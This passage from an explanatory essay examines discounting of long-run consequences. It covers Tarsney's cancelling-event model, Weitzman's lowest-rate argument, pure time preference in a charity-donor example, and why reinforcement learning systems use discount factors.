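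After the first thousand years, later events may cancel the benefit. A war could destroy the civilization that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a constant rate of $r$ a year, the probability that none has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$, so weighting the benefit by this probability is the same as discounting it at rate $r$.

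Suppose humanity stays on Earth and its existence is worth $v$, or 6 billion years of healthy life, each year. If the Earth remains habitable for $T$ years, the expected value of the research is

$$p\int_0^T v e^{-rt}\,dt \approx \frac{pv}{r} = \frac{0.00012}{r}$$

The approximation works if cancelling events are likely to happen well before $T$, which Tarsney sets at 500 million years. The research then beats the health programmes only if $r$ is below about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, or about one cancelling event every 80 million years.

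Tarsney also considers a future in which people settle other stars, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Any constant rate of cancelling events eventually outweighs this growth, so the total is finite, though it can be enormous.

| Average time between cancelling events | Value of research if humanity stays on Earth | Value of research if it settles other stars |
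|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Each value is a multiple of the health programmes' value. With settlement, the research is worth more than the health programmes if cancelling events are more than about 7,400 years apart. Tarsney can't say whether they are. A rate above one in a hundred years seems too high, but nothing clearly rules out rates so low that cancelling events would hardly matter before the last stars burn out.

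An agent who maximizes expected value must take account of this uncertainty, which strongly favours the research. Suppose she gives a probability of only one in a thousand to settlement of the stars and, if that happens, one in a thousand to a rate of one event in a million years or lower. The probability of both is one in a million, but the research would then be worth at least 47 million times as much as the health programmes, so this possibility alone contributes at least 47 times their value. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it rests on tiny probabilities of astronomical value. People also disagree about the probabilities. In one of Tarsney's scenarios, future people capture most of a star's energy and use it to run vast numbers of simulated minds. Tarsney gives this at least one chance in a million if humanity settles the stars, but an anonymous reviewer suggested the probability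 might be as low as $10^{-1000}$.

Tarsney's model assumes that the research makes survival more likely, so it doesn't address Greaves's problem, and Tarsney explicitly sets imprecise probabilities aside. If $p$ could be either $+2 \times 10^{-14}$ or $-2 \times 10^{-14}$, cancelling events would shrink the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion, and the donor still wouldn't know which to expect.

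Cancelling events could settle the charity case, because the donor can weigh a certain near-term gain against the long-run effect, but they would have to be frequent. The most pessimistic academic estimate of extinction risk that Tarsney knows of is from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century. If the long-run effect had only an even chance of lasting 100 years, the expected value of giving would range from −90 to +110. As Shiller argued, effects can also fade without extinction, but the donor would need evidence that this one fades at about 3 per cent a year.

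Tarsney also assumes that the choice doesn't affect the rate of cancelling events. This assumption fails for an act that might change the risk of extinction. If civilization is worth one unit a year and faces a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year, its expected value is $1/0.001$, or 1,000 units. Lowering the annual risk to 0.0999 per cent raises the value to about 1,001. So cutting the risk by one part in a thousand is worth about as much as a year of civilization. If nobody knows whether bed nets raise or lower the risk, the donor can't apply the same discount to both options, and she doesn't know which should get the larger one.

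### Uncertainty about the rate

A donor who can't settle on one rate might use the average of the plausible ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed why this is a mistake over long periods. He was writing about the return on capital, which investors use to compare present and future money, but the same mathematics applies to events that would cancel later consequences.

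Suppose the annual chance of cancellation is either 1 per cent or 5 per cent, with equal probability. The average is 3 per cent. But the probability that an effect lasts $t$ years is the average of the two survival probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99)^t + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95)^t$$

| Years ahead | Weight of the effect | Constant annual rate that gives the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 3% |
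| 100 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.003 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 1.07% |

The effective rate falls towards 1 per cent, the lowest rate that the agent considers possible. If the true rate is 5 per cent, hardly any effects last a century, so nearly all the weight at that distance comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 per cent. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* also explains this by noting that if an effect has already lasted a long time, its survival is evidence of a low rate.

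In the charity case, giving was better at a known discount rate of 3 per cent. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, the expected value of giving ranges from −27 to +47, so the comparison is indeterminate again.

The economist Christian Gollier found that Weitzman's reasoning about investments seems to support the opposite conclusion if one compares projects by their future value. Suppose a project costs 1 now and pays 20 in a century, and interest rates will be either 1 or 5 per cent throughout. The present value of the payment is 7.4 at the lower rate and 0.15 at the higher one. The average is 3.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so the project looks good. But if the 1 were left in the bank, it would grow to 2.7 or 131. The average is 67, which is more than the payment of 20, so the project looks bad. Freeman (2010) proved that choosing by expected future value can lead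 a planner to reject projects that increase expected well-being, because this method doesn't account for people's wish to spread their consumption evenly over time. He concluded that Weitzman was right, at least within the simple economy Weitzman had described. The puzzle doesn't arise with cancelling events, since the probability that an effect survives is the average in the formula above.

Doubt about pure time preference can have a similar result. In a paper on climate change, Weitzman observed that even a tiny probability of a discount rate near zero can make the expected discounted damage very large. Suppose the donor is 99 per cent confident that a pure time preference of 3 per cent is correct and 1 per cent confident in Ramsey's view. If she averages the discount factors, giving is worth between −1.4 and +21.4, so her 1 per cent credence is enough to make the comparison indeterminate.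 Philosophers dispute whether agents should average over moral views in this way, but a donor who refuses needs some other way to handle her doubt.

### Why reinforcement learning discounts

Designers of learning systems rarely choose a discount factor because they think later rewards matter less. Many of their systems run indefinitely, for instance to route internet traffic or control a data centre's temperature, so the total reward may grow without limit. Discounting keeps the total finite and makes learning easier. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that most methods that estimate discounted value become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

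The discount factor $\gamma$ can still change what the system does. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. It takes the smaller reward if $2\gamma^5 < 1$, which means $\gamma$ is below about 0.87. If both routes take equally long to return to the starting point, an agent that keeps taking the smaller reward earns half of what it could.

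A discount can even make a planner avoid its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting a "mathematical hack" and gives an example with six positions in a row. Moving from one end to the goal at the other takes five steps, with penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Staying at the starting end carries a penalty of 1 per step for ever. Without a discount, the planner should move to the goal, for a total penalty of 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty is about 11.4 for moving to the goal but only 10 for staying put for ever, so the planner never leaves.

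Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing the average reward per step over the long run instead. This also solves a problem that discounting causes in large tasks. By the usual definition, the best policy is the one with the highest discounted value from every situation. Such a policy exists if a system can store a separate action for each situation. In a large task the system has to use a more compact policy, and one such policy may do better from some situations while another does better from others, so neither is best. An engineer could rank the policies by averaging each one's discounted value across situations, weighted by how often the system encounters them. But that average equals the policy's average reward multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discount doesn't affect the ranking.

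In theory, a large enough discount factor also leads to the policy with the highest average reward. But how large it must be depends on how long actions take to produce rewards in the task, which the designer may not know beforehand. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a compromise that keeps a discount but adjusts it using the average reward. It suggests that ordinary discounting may explain why reinforcement learning had succeeded at games but not at continuing business problems such as those in operations research.

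Maximizing average reward works for a data centre, where similar situations keep recurring, but it would be a very odd moral standard for history. If a war caused a thousand years of misery and the world then recovered completely, the average over an endless future would be the same as if the war had never happened. A moral agent who followed this standard would give no weight to anything temporary and would have to base every decision on the distant future, which she knows least about.

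### What would justify 3 per cent?

A donor who accepts pure time preference can discount later consequences at 3 per cent a year and decide to give. She makes no error in calculating, but she has answered the objection only by adopting a moral view that Ramsey and Rawls rejected, and she is still just as uncertain about the long-run effect of her gift.

To discount later consequences, a donor who rejects pure time preference needs evidence about how long particular effects last. Suppose records from many villages showed that, a few generations after a child was saved, the population was the same as it would have been anyway. She could then discount the effect on population quite steeply, but she couldn't learn from these records how long the effects of an invention or a weakened government last. Plutonium with a half-life of 24,000 years decays by only about 0.003 per cent a year. An agent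 who applies one discount rate to all of these is not relying on evidence about any of them.

The evidence may not single out a rate, just as it does not single out a value for $p$. Weitzman's average requires a probability for each possible rate. If the donor can say only that the rate is between 1 and 5 per cent, she has to consider the whole range, and at 1 per cent giving could be worth anything from −63 to +83. The discount would settle her choice only if the lowest rate the evidence allows were above about 2.95 per cent.
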